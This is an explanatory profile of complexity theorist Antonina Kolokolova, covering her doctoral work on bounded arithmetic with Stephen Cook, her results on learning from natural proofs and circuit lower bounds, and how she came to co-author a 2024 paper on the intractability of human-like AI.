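# Antonina Kolokolova: complexity theorist and co-author of a disputed theorem on human-like AI

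## Who is Antonina Kolokolova, and what was the doctoral work with Stephen Cook about?

Antonina Kolokolova is a theoretical computer scientist at Memorial University of Newfoundland in St. John's, Canada. Kolokolova works mainly on computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources any algorithm needs to solve a given problem, and on neighbouring parts of mathematical logic. Readers outside the field are most likely to come across Kolokolova's name in arguments about artificial intelligence. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), published in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, claims to prove that building human-like AI by learning from data is intractable. Kolokolova is the fifth of its six authors. "Intractable" is a technical term of complexity theory, and the proof belongs to that field, although most of the paper is about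 cognitive science.

### Career

Kolokolova earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and mathematics from the University of Arizona in 1998, with honours work in both subjects. The computer science project, supervised by Toniann Pitassi, was on proof complexity, the study of how long proofs must be in a given formal system. Kolokolova then went to the University of Toronto for graduate study under Stephen Cook, who had proved one of the founding theorems of complexity theory in 1971. The master's thesis, from 2000, was titled "V-Horn: a Horn-based second-order theory of arithmetic", so Kolokolova was already working on V-Horn, the main object of the doctoral work, before the doctorate.

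Kolokolova's thesis, *Systems of bounded arithmetic from descriptive complexity*, is 155 pages long. An older homepage of Kolokolova's dates the defence to October 2004, while a CV that Kolokolova compiled in about 2022 dates the degree to 2005 and gives a slightly wrong title for the thesis. The correct title appears in the bibliographic listing *Antonina Kolokolova*, which includes at least 41 papers from 2001 to 2025.

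Kolokolova visited the Mathematical Institute of the Czech Academy of Sciences in Prague in autumn 2004 and summer 2005, and held a postdoctoral fellowship of the Pacific Institute for the Mathematical Sciences at Simon Fraser University from January 2005 to May 2007. Kolokolova joined Memorial University of Newfoundland as an assistant professor in July 2007 and became an associate professor in September 2015. Kolokolova's homepage there still gives that rank, and its latest teaching notice is for autumn 2024. Kolokolova also made longer research visits to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2009–10 and, several times, to the Simons Institute in Berkeley, including for its 2018 programme on the brain and computation. One of Kolokolova's papers, on learning algorithms, won a best paper award at the Computational Complexity Conference in 2016.

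By about 2022, Kolokolova had supervised seven research master's students to completion, some with a co-supervisor. Two former honours students, Robert Robere and Noah Fleming, had become faculty members at McGill and Memorial. Student societies at Memorial gave Kolokolova teaching awards for 2014–15, 2017–18 and 2018–19. Kolokolova co-organised workshops in Banff on proof complexity (2011) and the theory behind satisfiability solvers (2014), and a 2021 semester on satisfiability at the Simons Institute. Kolokolova also sat on the scientific committee of a 2019 symposium in Toronto in honour of Cook's work.

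### Polynomial time, NP and circuits

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most some fixed power of the input's length. For an input of 100 symbols, a bound of n³ allows a million steps, whereas a bound of 2ⁿ allows about 10³⁰. Complexity theorists write P for the class of yes-or-no problems that polynomial-time algorithms solve, and they usually define a "tractable" problem as one in P. One attraction of the class is its robustness. As Kolokolova explains in *Expressing vs. proving*, an overview for newcomers, P stays the same under many changes in the definition of a computer, and feeding the output of one polynomial-time algorithm into another produces an algorithm that also runs in polynomial time.

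NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A standard example is three-colouring, the problem of deciding whether one can colour every point of a graph (a set of points, some joined by lines) red, green or blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Checking a proposed colouring takes one pass over the lines, but finding one may be much harder, since a graph with n points has 3ⁿ candidate colourings.

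A reduction is a method that solves one problem by using a solver for another. If problem A reduces to problem B in polynomial time, then a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. The direction is easy to get backwards. To show that a new problem is hard, one takes a problem already thought to be hard and reduces it to the new one. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. Cook's 1971 theorem established the first NP-complete problem, satisfiability, which is the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. Three-colouring is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP.

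Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026) informally states the question as whether everything efficiently verifiable is efficiently computable. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a statement about computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), describes this statement as a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. The original question remains open, and the Oxford researcher Varun Kanade thinks it still needs new mathematical methods, according to 张 (2026) in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

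Most statements that a problem is intractable are therefore conditional on P ≠ NP or on a similar conjecture about randomised algorithms. They are also weaker than people often assume, because "intractable" means only that a problem can't be solved in polynomial time, which leaves room for running times well short of exponential. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, would have ruled out such running times for a basic version of satisfiability. OpenAI refuted it in late October 2026, as Aaronson noted in *Podcast about the Topic* (2026).

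Complexity theorists also study Boolean circuits, networks of AND, OR and NOT gates that compute a yes-or-no function of a fixed number of bits. A circuit's size is its number of gates. Because each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, solving a problem takes a family of circuits, one for each length. Every polynomial-time algorithm translates into a family of polynomial-size circuits, so a proof that some NP problem needs larger circuits would show P ≠ NP. A proof that a function needs circuits above a stated size is called a circuit lower bound. Such proofs are scarce, but strong ones exist for a few classes of circuits, including AC⁰, the circuits of polynomial size whose depth (the number of layers of gates) stays constant as the input grows. AC⁰ circuits can add two binary numbers but cannot multiply them or compute parity (whether a string has an odd number of ones).

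### Matching problems with formulas

The doctoral work starts from the observation that, in logic, a "hard" property may be hard to compute, hard to describe in a formal language, or hard to prove things about. Descriptive complexity relates description to computation by studying what kind of formula is needed to express the problems in a given class.

Ronald Fagin gave the first result of this sort in 1974. Fagin showed that the problems in NP are exactly those that one can express by existential second-order formulas, meaning formulas that begin "there exist sets such that…" and continue with ordinary statements about individual elements. Three-colouring fits at once. A graph is three-colourable if there exist sets P, Q and R of points such that, for all points x and y:

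- x is in P, or in Q, or in R;
- if a line joins x and y, they are not both in P, not both in Q, and not both in R.

The sets are the solution that one would have to guess, and the rest of the formula is the check.

P needs a more restricted language. Erich Grädel found one in the early 1990s by allowing only Horn clauses after the opening quantifiers. A Horn clause either has the form "if these conditions hold, then this element belongs to that guessed set" or forbids some combination of conditions. Grädel proved that, when the elements are ordered, second-order existential formulas with Horn clauses express exactly the problems in P.

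An example shows why the restriction makes problems easy. Take four clauses about the variables x1, x2 and x3: "x1"; "x1 implies x2"; "x1 and x2 imply x3"; and "not x3". The algorithm starts with every variable false and looks for a clause that fails. The first clause fails, and only making x1 true can repair it. The second clause then fails, which forces x2 to be true, and the third forces x3 to be true. Now the last clause fails, and it can't be repaired by making another variable true. Every change was forced, so no assignment satisfies all four clauses. The algorithm never guesses and never changes a variable back to false, so it changes each variable at most once. With a clause such as "x1 or x2", it would have to guess, because the clause can be repaired in two ways and the algorithm would have to try both.

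Only one clause in the colouring formula breaks the Horn rule, the one that puts x in P or Q or R. Cook and Kolokolova use this example in *A second-order system for polytime reasoning based on Grädel's theorem* (2003) to show the limits of Horn formulas. Three-colouring is NP-complete, so no Horn formula can express it unless P = NP. Parity, however, does have a Horn description. The formula uses two sets, Even and Odd, to record whether the number of ones before each position is even or odd. Position zero belongs to Even. Each 1 in the string switches the record from one set to the other, and each 0 leaves it unchanged. No position may belong to both sets, and the final position must belong to Odd. On the string 1011 the record runs even, odd, odd, even, odd, so the formula is true. This short formula expresses a property outside AC⁰, the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of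 polynomial size can solve.

The proof of Grädel's theorem extends both examples. Given a Horn formula and an input, one writes out a copy of the clauses for each possible value of the element variables. There are only polynomially many copies, so the forced-deduction algorithm can check in polynomial time whether they can all be satisfied. For the converse, one records the run of a polynomial-time machine as a table with one row per time step. A deterministic machine has only one possible next step, so each row determines the next, and "if the row looks like this, the next row looks like that" is a Horn clause. A nondeterministic machine, the kind that defines NP, may have several possible next steps, and describing them takes clauses with several positive alternatives, which are not Horn.

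### A theory that reasons with polynomial-time concepts

Bounded arithmetic addresses the corresponding question about proof. Ordinary formal arithmetic allows induction on any property its language can express, including properties no computer could decide. Theories of bounded arithmetic restrict these properties so that proofs use only concepts of a given computational complexity. Cook introduced PV, the first theory for polynomial-time reasoning, in 1975, and Samuel Buss's 1985 doctoral thesis added a family of theories for different complexity classes.

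Cook and Kolokolova saw drawbacks in the existing theories for P. PV and its relatives have an infinite vocabulary because they add a separate symbol for every polynomial-time function. Buss's theory S¹₂ avoids this but permits induction on NP properties, so it is probably stronger than a theory of polynomial-time reasoning should be. Proving that it is stronger would require separating complexity classes that nobody has yet separated.

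V-Horn, which Cook and Kolokolova first presented in *A Second-Order System for Polytime Reasoning Using Grädel's Theorem* (2001), uses Grädel's formulas to do without both. (The papers on it write V₁-Horn; Kolokolova later shortened the name.) The theory speaks of natural numbers and of finite sets of numbers, which double as strings of bits. Fifteen simple axioms govern addition, multiplication, order and the length of a string. The rest of its power comes from comprehension, a rule that says which sets exist. For every Horn formula φ and every bound y, V-Horn has the axiom

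∃X ≤ y ∀z < y (X(z) ↔ φ(z)).

In words, there is a set X that contains exactly the numbers below y for which φ is true. By Grädel's theorem, the formulas φ define the polynomial-time properties, so V-Horn can form a set whenever a polynomial-time algorithm can decide which numbers belong to it.

Induction follows from the axioms, so it is not included among them. If X is a nonempty set, comprehension yields the set Y of all numbers smaller than every element of X. The length of a set is defined as one more than its largest element, or zero if the set is empty, so the length of Y is the smallest element of X. Hence every nonempty set has a least element. Suppose a property holds for 0 and passes from each number to the next, but fails somewhere below a given bound. The set of failures then has a least element, which cannot be 0. The property holds for the number just before that element but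 does not pass to the element itself, which contradicts the assumption.

The most laborious part of the 2003 paper shows that V-Horn can describe its own decision procedure. Cook and Kolokolova wrote a Horn formula that encodes a complete run of the forced-deduction algorithm on any other Horn formula, and proved inside the theory that the run gives the right answer. A Horn formula can therefore encode the run and reverse its answer, which lets V-Horn prove that the negation of every Horn formula is equivalent to another Horn formula. This is not obvious from the syntax, since negation turns "there exist sets" into "for all sets", which appears to fall outside Grädel's language. The result formalizes the fact that P is closed under complement, because an algorithm that decides a question also decides its opposite.

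The second result is that V-Horn needs only finitely many axioms, although its comprehension rule seems to supply infinitely many, one for each formula. A single formula that evaluates all the others can replace them. Cook and Kolokolova also proved V-Horn equivalent to the extended version of Cook's PV. From this they deduced that a finite set of axioms suffices for an important class of theorems of Buss's S¹₂, those stating that for every input there is an object of bounded size with a checkable property. This answered an open question.

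V-Horn is called a theory "for" polynomial time because its provably total functions are exactly the polynomial-time functions. A function is provably total in a theory if the theory proves that it has a value for every input. A proof in V-Horn that some object always exists therefore guarantees a fast way of finding one. Kolokolova's overview restates a similar, older theorem of Buss: if the theory V¹, the counterpart of S¹₂ in this setting, proves that a problem and its complement both lie in NP, then the problem is in P. In *Foundations of Proof Complexity*, Cook and Nguyen (2006) describe the underlying aim of such theories as determining how complex the concepts in a mathematical proof have to be.

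### The theory for NL and the general method

In 2004, Cook and Kolokolova applied the method to a smaller class, NL, in *A second-order theory for NL*. NL, or nondeterministic logarithmic space, contains the problems that a machine able to guess can solve with memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, which is only enough for a few pointers into the input. The typical NL problem is reachability, which means deciding whether a directed graph contains a path from one point to another. The machine guesses the path one step at a time and stores only its current position.

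Grädel had matched this class with Krom formulas, in which each clause mentions the guessed sets at most twice. These formulas are linked to reachability because a clause "a or b" amounts to two implications, "if not a, then b" and "if not b, then a". If each implication is drawn as an arrow in a graph, the clauses contradict one another exactly when some variable has a path to its own negation and another path back.

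The theory V-Krom has the same fifteen axioms as V-Horn, but with comprehension for Krom formulas instead of Horn ones. The difficulty was with complements. A guessed path proves that a point is reachable, but it is far from obvious how guessing could prove that a point is unreachable, and without that the functions associated with NL do not combine properly. Neil Immerman and Róbert Szelepcsényi had independently solved this problem in the late 1980s by counting the points reachable from the start, first in total and then leaving out the target. If the start leads to three points, including itself, and one can find three reachable points other than the target, then the target is unreachable. Cook and Kolokolova formalised the entire argument within V-Krom. The only earlier theory for NL, by Peter Clote and Gaisi Takeuti, had relied on Immerman and Szelepcsényi's theorem without proving it.

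Kolokolova's doctoral thesis generalizes the two cases. The method starts with a logic that describes a complexity class and adds comprehension for its formulas to a weak base theory whose own concepts are those of AC⁰. The resulting theory has the right strength if it can prove that the class is closed under simple operations, including complement, and if algorithms within the class can find the sets whose existence the formulas assert. P and NL meet these conditions. For symmetric logarithmic space, the class associated with reachability in undirected graphs, Kolokolova obtained only a weaker result. The method does not extend to NP, because nobody knows whether NP is closed under complement, and even a proof that it is would help only if it could be carried out in V¹.

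It is hard to say from the published record how much of this was Kolokolova's own work. The papers on V-Horn and V-Krom are joint, and in *Expressing vs. proving* Kolokolova thanks Cook for "suggesting many of the ideas" as well as the framework. The general conditions appeared under Kolokolova's name alone, in the thesis and in *Closure Properties of Weak Systems of Bounded Arithmetic* in 2005. Satoru Kuroda soon used the same framework to build a theory for another class, LogCFL.

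The overview also raises the broader question of when the basic facts about a complexity class can be proved using only concepts from within that class. For P and NL, closure under complement can be proved this way. Omer Reingold's 2005 algorithm solves undirected reachability in logarithmic space without guessing, but Kolokolova regarded this case as unclear because the algorithm's correctness proof might need stronger reasoning than the class itself provides. Logicians have since asked the same kind of question about the field's central conjectures. Oliveira (2025), in *Meta-Mathematics of Computational Complexity Theory*, surveys attempts to establish which complexity bounds can and cannot be proved in theories of bounded arithmetic, and lists among the open problems whether a feasible proof that P = NP could exist.

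## What has Kolokolova's research shown about the limits of proof and learning?

In Kolokolova's doctoral work, a V-Horn proof that an object always exists guarantees a fast way to find it. Much of Kolokolova's later research also extracts algorithms from proofs. The best-known example is the award-winning *Learning Algorithms from Natural Proofs* (2016), by Marco Carmosino, Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Kolokolova. It shows how to turn a certain kind of proof that small circuits cannot compute some function into an algorithm for learning the functions that small circuits can compute.

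Kolokolova has worked with these three co-authors for years. Kabanets, of Simon Fraser University, co-wrote nearly all the complexity papers described below. Impagliazzo is at the University of California, San Diego, where Carmosino also was in 2016. Their joint papers list authors alphabetically, so the order of names doesn't show who contributed what.

### Learning, queries and natural proofs

The standard formal account of learning from examples is Leslie Valiant's 1984 "probably approximately correct" (PAC) model. An unknown function f labels every string of n bits yes or no. The learner receives strings x drawn from some probability distribution, each with its label f(x). With high probability, the learner must output a rule that mislabels only a small share of further strings from the same distribution. Valiant required the same learner to succeed for every distribution.

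The 2016 paper makes the task easier in two ways. It measures error over the uniform distribution, in which all n-bit strings are equally likely, and it allows membership queries, in which the learner chooses any string and asks for its label. This is like letting a doctor invent a patient and ask for the diagnosis, instead of learning only from the patients who turn up.

Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich introduced natural proofs in the 1990s to describe what most known circuit lower bounds have in common. Such a proof contains a test that one can apply to a function's truth table, the list of its values on all 2ⁿ inputs. The test has to meet three conditions:

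- it runs in time polynomial in the length of the table;
- it accepts a sizeable share of all truth tables;
- it rejects every function that small circuits of the class in question can compute.

Any function that passes the test is therefore hard for the class. Razborov's lower bound for constant-depth circuits with parity gates, for example, contains a test that builds matrices from the truth table and accepts if one of them has high enough rank. Razborov and Rudich saw these tests mainly as an obstacle. A test that separates easy functions from random ones can also break the pseudorandom functions used in cryptography, which are easy to compute but look random. If a class of circuits can compute secure pseudorandom functions, no natural proof can establish a lower bound against that class.

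### From a test to a learner

Carmosino and colleagues used the same kind of test constructively. Their algorithm starts from a pseudorandom generator that Noam Nisan and Avi Wigderson had designed, which stretches a short random seed into a long string with the help of a function f. The seed z has about n² bits. One fixes L sets of positions in the seed, S₁ to S_L, each of size n, such that any two share at most log L positions. The output is

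G(z) = f(z|S₁) f(z|S₂) … f(z|S_L),

where z|S₁ means the bits of z at the positions in S₁. Nisan and Wigderson proved that if f is hard enough for circuits, no small circuit can tell this output from random bits. Their proof is constructive: from any test that does tell them apart, one can build a small circuit that approximates f.

The learner applies the generator to the unknown function f, which is known to be easy. For a fixed seed z, the output is a string of L bits, which is the truth table of a smaller function that maps a position i to f(z|Sᵢ). A circuit for this smaller function selects the bits of z indexed by Sᵢ and feeds them to a circuit for f. If f belongs to the class and circuits in the class can also do the selecting, the smaller function is easy too. The natural proof's test then breaks the generator, because it rejects every string the generator produces but accepts a good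 share of random strings.

To turn this failure into a circuit for f, the learner picks a position i at random, fills that position and all later ones with random bits, and fixes every bit of the seed outside Sᵢ at random. The input x whose label it wants will occupy the seed positions in Sᵢ. The positions before i must hold true values of f, but each earlier set shares at most log L seed positions with Sᵢ, so at most L different inputs can arise at each earlier position as x varies. With L = 1,024, for instance, two sets share at most 10 seed positions, which allows at most 1,024 inputs. The learner uses membership queries to get all these values in advance and stores them in a table.

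The circuit then takes x, looks up the earlier values and runs the test on the whole string. If the test rejects, the string looks like the generator's output, so the random bit at position i was probably the correct label, and the circuit outputs it. If the test accepts, the circuit outputs the opposite bit. A single circuit may be useless, but with reasonable probability it beats random guessing by about 1/L. The learner builds many circuits, checks each on random inputs and keeps the best.

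Learning in Valiant's sense requires a larger margin than 1/L, so the authors ran the generator on an amplified version of f, which takes many inputs at once and returns the parity of f's values on a chosen subset of them. Known decoding methods convert a circuit that predicts this parity slightly better than chance into one that computes f on almost all inputs. Parity is too hard for circuits that count modulo a prime other than 2, so for these the authors used a sum modulo that prime and converted the result to a bit with John von Neumann's trick for getting fair coin tosses from a biased coin.

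They called the argument "play-to-lose" because they apply the generator to a function for which its output cannot pass for random, and they get the information they want from that failure. Theorists usually apply such a generator in the hope that its output will pass for random.

### The result for AC⁰[p]

The main application is to AC⁰[p], which is AC⁰ with added gates for counting modulo a fixed prime p. Using membership queries, the algorithm learns any function in AC⁰[p] over the uniform distribution, to within an error of 1/poly(n), in quasi-polynomial time, meaning n raised to a power of log n. For n = 1,024, a bound of n^(log n) allows 2¹⁰⁰ steps, which is too many to carry out but far fewer than the 2¹⁰²⁴ entries in the truth table.

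The running time depends on the strength of the lower bound. The learner's time is polynomial in L, so shorter outputs make it faster, but a shorter truth table also makes easy functions harder to tell from random ones. The known tests for AC⁰[p] work against circuits of size up to about 2 to the power mᶜ on m input bits, where c is a constant below 1 that depends on the depth. The smaller function has m = log L input bits and circuits of size polynomial in n, so mᶜ must exceed a multiple of log n. This makes m a power of log n and L quasi-polynomial in n. A natural proof against circuits of fully exponential size would give a polynomial-time learner.

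Nathan Linial, Yishay Mansour and Nisan had already used Fourier analysis to learn AC⁰ itself in quasi-polynomial time from random examples alone. Their argument fails for circuits with parity gates, and that case stayed open for more than 25 years, according to Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024). The blog chose the 2016 result as one of its favourite theorems of the decade, in memory of Rudich. *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (2020) calls the result a landmark.

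The new theorem doesn't include the older one. Carmosino and colleagues proved that AC⁰ circuits cannot carry out the generator's selection step, so the method applies only to classes at least as powerful as AC⁰[p]. The learned circuit may also fall outside the class being learned. Karchmer's *Distributional PAC-Learning from Nisan's Natural Proofs* gives both positive and negative results on removing the method's restrictions to the uniform distribution, membership queries and sufficiently powerful circuits.

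### Other functions and other distributions

The first follow-up, *Agnostic Learning from Tolerant Natural Proofs* (Carmosino, Impagliazzo and colleagues, 2017), dropped the assumption that f belongs to AC⁰[p]. An "agnostic" learner aims to approximate f nearly as well as the best function in the class does. If that function disagrees with f on a fraction opt of inputs, the algorithm finds a circuit that disagrees with f on a fraction at most opt times a power of log n. This requires the natural proof's test to be tolerant, meaning that it also rejects functions merely close to easy ones, as the known tests for AC⁰[p] do. The learner still uses membership queries, and both errors are still averages over all n-bit strings.

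That last condition matters because a circuit that is right on 99% of strings under the uniform distribution could be wrong on every string that occurs in practice, if those strings are a tiny part of the total. *Learning with distributional inverters* (2021), by Eric Binnendyk, Carmosino, Kolokolova, Ramyaa Ramyaa and Manuel Sabin, gives the example of image classification, where nobody measures accuracy on uniformly random pixels. The paper extends uniform-distribution learning to some sampleable distributions, which are those from which an efficient algorithm can draw examples.

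Suppose a sampler S turns random bits r into an example x = S(r). The function g(r) = f(S(r)) takes uniformly random bits, so the existing algorithm can learn a circuit h for g, provided the class is rich enough to contain g. Labeling a new example x then requires an inverter, an algorithm that finds bits r such that S(r) = x. The label is h(r).

The inverter must choose randomly among all suitable r. If it always returned the same one, it might pick the bits on which h is wrong, and a small error in h could become a large error on real examples. With a nearly uniform choice, the final error is at most the error of h plus the inverter's deviation from uniformity.

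Such inverters are easy to build for product distributions, in which each bit of x is 1 with its own probability, independently of the other bits. For example, to produce a 1 with probability 3/8, the sampler draws three random bits, reads them as a number from 0 to 7 and returns 1 if the number is below 3. To invert a 1, the inverter picks 0, 1 or 2 at random. Binnendyk and colleagues can therefore learn AC⁰[p] over every product distribution with a short description, without any unproved assumption. Their algorithm again runs in quasi-polynomial time and uses membership queries.

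Their second theorem covers all sampleable distributions and all polynomial-size circuits, but it assumes a natural proof against general circuits of exponential size. The test in such a proof would be used both to learn g and to invert the sampler. It would also invert every one-way function (a function that is easy to compute and hard to invert), so the theorem has no application if secure cryptography is possible. Even if such a proof exists, the learner may depend on the distribution, whereas PAC learning in Valiant's sense requires one algorithm for all distributions. They left this gap open.

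### The Minimum Circuit Size Problem

A perfect test for easy functions would solve the Minimum Circuit Size Problem (MCSP). The input is a truth table of length N = 2ⁿ and a number s, and the task is to decide whether some circuit of size at most s computes the function. MCSP is in NP because one can check a proposed circuit against every entry in the table. The 2016 argument implies that a fast randomised algorithm for MCSP would make every function with small circuits learnable over the uniform distribution with membership queries.

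Whether MCSP is NP-hard was still a major open question when Binnendyk and colleagues wrote in 2021. The next year, Shuichi Hirahara proved that a version with incomplete truth tables is NP-hard. A more modest aim is to show that small circuits of a restricted kind cannot solve MCSP. In *AC0[p] Lower Bounds against MCSP via the Coin Problem* (2019), Kolokolova, Alexander Golovnev, Rahul Ilango, Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Avishay Tal proved that AC⁰[p] circuits of depth d need size at least exp(N^(0.49/d)) to solve it. Earlier lower bounds for MCSP had relied on pseudorandom generators secure against the circuits in question, and none strong enough was available for AC⁰[p].

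The authors instead compared truth tables filled in by tossing coins. If the coin shows 1 only 1% of the time, the resulting function typically has circuits of size at most 0.1 × N/n. With a fair coin, it typically needs circuits of size at least 0.9 × N/n. If the probability rises from 1% to 50% in about N^0.49 equal steps, the expected circuit size must jump by at least roughly N^0.51/n at some step. Changing one entry in a truth table changes the circuit size by only about n gates, so an individual function's circuit size stays within about √N × n² of the expected size. For large N the jump is bigger than these fluctuations, so a solver for MCSP can distinguish the two neighbouring coins.

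After some rescaling, the solver can distinguish a fair coin from one with a bias of about N^(−0.49). Other researchers had already shown that this takes exponentially large AC⁰[p] circuits, so the same must hold for MCSP. The theorem leaves open whether a polynomial-time algorithm could solve MCSP, since AC⁰[p] is much weaker than P. *Lifting for Constant-Depth Circuits and Applications to MCSP*, a later paper by Carmosino, Hoover and colleagues, shows how to turn a function that is hard at one depth into a related function that is hard at the next, with a restriction on the bottom gates.

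Kolokolova's most recent paper with Kabanets studies programs instead of circuits. It appeared in July 2025 as *Chain Rules for Time-Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity*, and a March 2026 revision is titled *Kolmogorov's Approach to P vs. NP*. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Without a time limit, a chain rule says that the shortest description of x and y together is as long, up to a small error, as the shortest description of y plus the shortest description of x given y. With a time limit, this may fail. Suppose one can compute y quickly from x but cannot quickly recover x from y. Then a description of x needs almost nothing added to describe the pair, but starting with y leaves part of x still to be described.

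In the late 1960s Andrey Kolmogorov suggested that disproving the time-bounded chain rule might be a way to prove P ≠ NP. Researchers showed in 1995 that P = NP implies the rule for two strings, so disproving it for two strings would prove P ≠ NP. Kabanets and Kolokolova studied the rule for any number of strings, with a permitted error that is small relative to their total length. They proved that this rule holds if and only if two conditions are met: some problem solvable in exponential time needs exponentially large circuits, and a fast algorithm can approximate time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity when given a second string as help. If that approximation problem is NP-hard, which is known only under cryptographic assumptions, the chain rule is equivalent to P = NP, so any proof that P ≠ NP would also disprove the rule. The proof of the equivalence again uses natural properties, in this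 case tests that separate strings with short, fast programs from random ones.

### What theories can and cannot prove

Natural proofs are one of several barriers to settling P versus NP. An older one, relativization, affects arguments that treat programs as black boxes. Such arguments stay valid if every machine gains an oracle, a device that answers some fixed kind of question in one step. P equals NP with some oracles but not with others, so no such argument can decide the question. Around 1990, complexity theorists got around this barrier by replacing logical formulas with polynomials. One result was IP = PSPACE, which states that the problems solvable with polynomial memory are exactly those whose answers a prover can demonstrate to a fast randomised verifier by exchanging messages. In *Algebrization* (2008), Aaronson and Wigderson identified a barrier that also affects these algebraic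 methods.

Impagliazzo, Kabanets and Kolokolova restated that barrier in terms of axioms in *An Axiomatic Approach to Algebrization* (2009). They added one axiom, Arithmetic Checkability, to a theory of relativizing arguments. The axiom expresses the idea that polynomials can be used to check computations. The extended theory proves IP = PSPACE and most of the other known algebrizing results, but can't settle P versus NP. It also can't prove NEXP = MIP, a known theorem about verifiers who question several provers, so the limit applies to a particular set of tools, and mathematicians already have methods that go beyond them.

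Two later papers concern bounded arithmetic, the family of weak theories Kolokolova studied in her doctoral work. Both use a theorem of logic that extracts procedures from proofs. Suppose Cook's theory PV proves that, for every input length n, a small circuit solves a given problem. The proof then yields a fixed number of fast procedures. The first outputs a circuit. If that circuit is wrong, the second receives an input on which it fails and outputs another circuit, and so on until one is correct.

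*LEARN-Uniform Circuit Lower Bounds and Provability in Bounded Arithmetic* (2021), by Carmosino, Kabanets, Kolokolova and Igor Oliveira, studies learning with equivalence queries, in which the learner submits a complete circuit and is told either that it is correct or where it goes wrong. Circuits are LEARN-uniform if a polynomial-time algorithm can find them in this way with a limited number of queries. The paper proves that, for every k, P contains a problem for which no such algorithm can find circuits of size nᵏ with a constant number of queries. For some problems in NP, even a number of queries that grows slowly with n is not enough.

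It follows that PV cannot prove that small circuits exist for these problems. Such circuits might still exist, but proving it would take stronger reasoning. Kolokolova and her co-authors extended the method to randomised learners and to APC₁, a theory that can formalise a large part of modern complexity theory. APC₁ cannot prove both that NP is hard for randomised algorithms and that NP has polynomial-size circuits for infinitely many input lengths, even if both are true.

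*Provability of the Circuit Size Hierarchy and Its Consequences* (Carmosino, Kabanets and colleagues, 2025) applies the same logic to a widely accepted theorem. The circuit size hierarchy states that larger circuits can compute more functions. If a > b ≥ 1, some functions have circuits of size nᵃ but none of size nᵇ. The usual proof, which goes back to Claude Shannon in 1949, is a counting argument. There are more functions than small circuits, so some function must be hard, but the proof does not identify one.

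The authors, who again include Kolokolova and Oliveira, with Dimitrios Tsintsilidas, found that Buss's theory T²₂ can prove the hierarchy for b > 1. The weaker theory T¹₂ permits induction only on NP properties. If T¹₂ could also prove the hierarchy, the extracted procedures would make the hard function explicit enough to show that some problem decidable in polynomial time with access to an NP solver needs circuits of size at least n^(1+ε), for some ε > 0. Nobody had proved such a lower bound when the paper appeared. This can be seen as a reason to look for a proof in T¹₂ or as a sign that one will be hard to find. For formulas, which are circuits that cannot reuse intermediate results, the authors found a proof in the still weaker PV₁, the first-order version of Cook's PV. The proof shows that parity has formulas of size about n² but none much smaller than n^(3/2).

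### Solvers and applied work

Kolokolova has also studied the programs used in practice to solve satisfiability problems. When such a solver finds that a formula has no solution, the record of its search amounts to a proof, so a lower bound on the length of proofs is also a lower bound on the solver's running time. *Stabbing Planes* (2017), written with Paul Beame, Noah Fleming, Impagliazzo, Denis Pankratov, Toniann Pitassi and Robert Robere, defines a proof system for whole-number solutions to linear inequalities. Each step splits the search into two cases, ax ≤ b − 1 and ax ≥ b, and discards the region between them, which contains no whole-number solutions. *On the Power and Limitations of Branch and Cut* (2021) explains that the system generalizes an older one, Cutting Planes, and is a closer model of the branch-and-bound solvers used in optimisation. With Vijay Ganesh and Robere, Kolokolova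 analysed SMT solvers, which combine satisfiability with other theories, such as arithmetic. *Limits of CDCL Learning via Merge Resolution* (2023) examines the standard modern satisfiability solvers, which learn a new clause from each dead end. It studies how much longer their proofs must be than the shortest ones in resolution, the proof system underlying them.

Kolokolova has also co-written a smaller, separate group of applied machine-learning papers. One from 2020 used a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other, to compose Irish tunes. Kolokolova's CV lists six of its seven other authors as undergraduate research assistants. The listing *Antonina Kolokolova* also includes Banksformer, a 2022 model that generates synthetic sequences of bank transactions, and a 2024 paper on choosing classifiers for brain–computer interfaces.

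## How did Kolokolova come to co-author a paper on AI and cognitive science, and what does it prove?

No published account explains how Kolokolova came to work on *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. Its first and corresponding author is Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University in the Netherlands who uses complexity theory to examine theories of the mind. The other four co-authors are Olivia Guest, also at Radboud; Federico Adolfi, at research institutions in Frankfurt and Bristol; Ronald de Haan, at the University of Amsterdam's logic institute; and Patricia Rich, in the philosophy department at Bayreuth. Kolokolova's CV, from about 2022, lists no paper with any of the five.

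### The route to the paper

Kolokolova and van Rooij had been in contact by August 2014, nine years before the preprint. Dagstuhl's *Resource-bounded Problem Solving* (2014), the web page of a week-long seminar at a German computer science centre, lists van Rooij as one of four organisers and Kolokolova as a participant. The organisers wanted complexity theorists and psychologists to exchange results, because they thought psychologists had made too little use of complexity theory. Todd Wareham, Kolokolova's colleague in the computer science department at Memorial, was another organiser. He had been publishing with van Rooij since at least 2005 on how much computation models of decision-making and analogy require.

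Haxhimusa, van Rooij and colleagues (2014), who edited the seminar's report, list Kolokolova in a working group that van Rooij helped to organise. Complexity theorists normally count a computer's time and memory, and the group discussed whether they could instead count a brain's resources, such as neurons, connections and spikes (the pulses neurons send one another). Five months after the seminar, one of Kolokolova's students began a master's degree that led to a thesis on training networks of spiking neurons. Another of her students had finished a thesis that July on "structure approximation", the problem of finding an answer that resembles the best one. Van Rooij and Wareham had helped to develop a theory of structure approximation.

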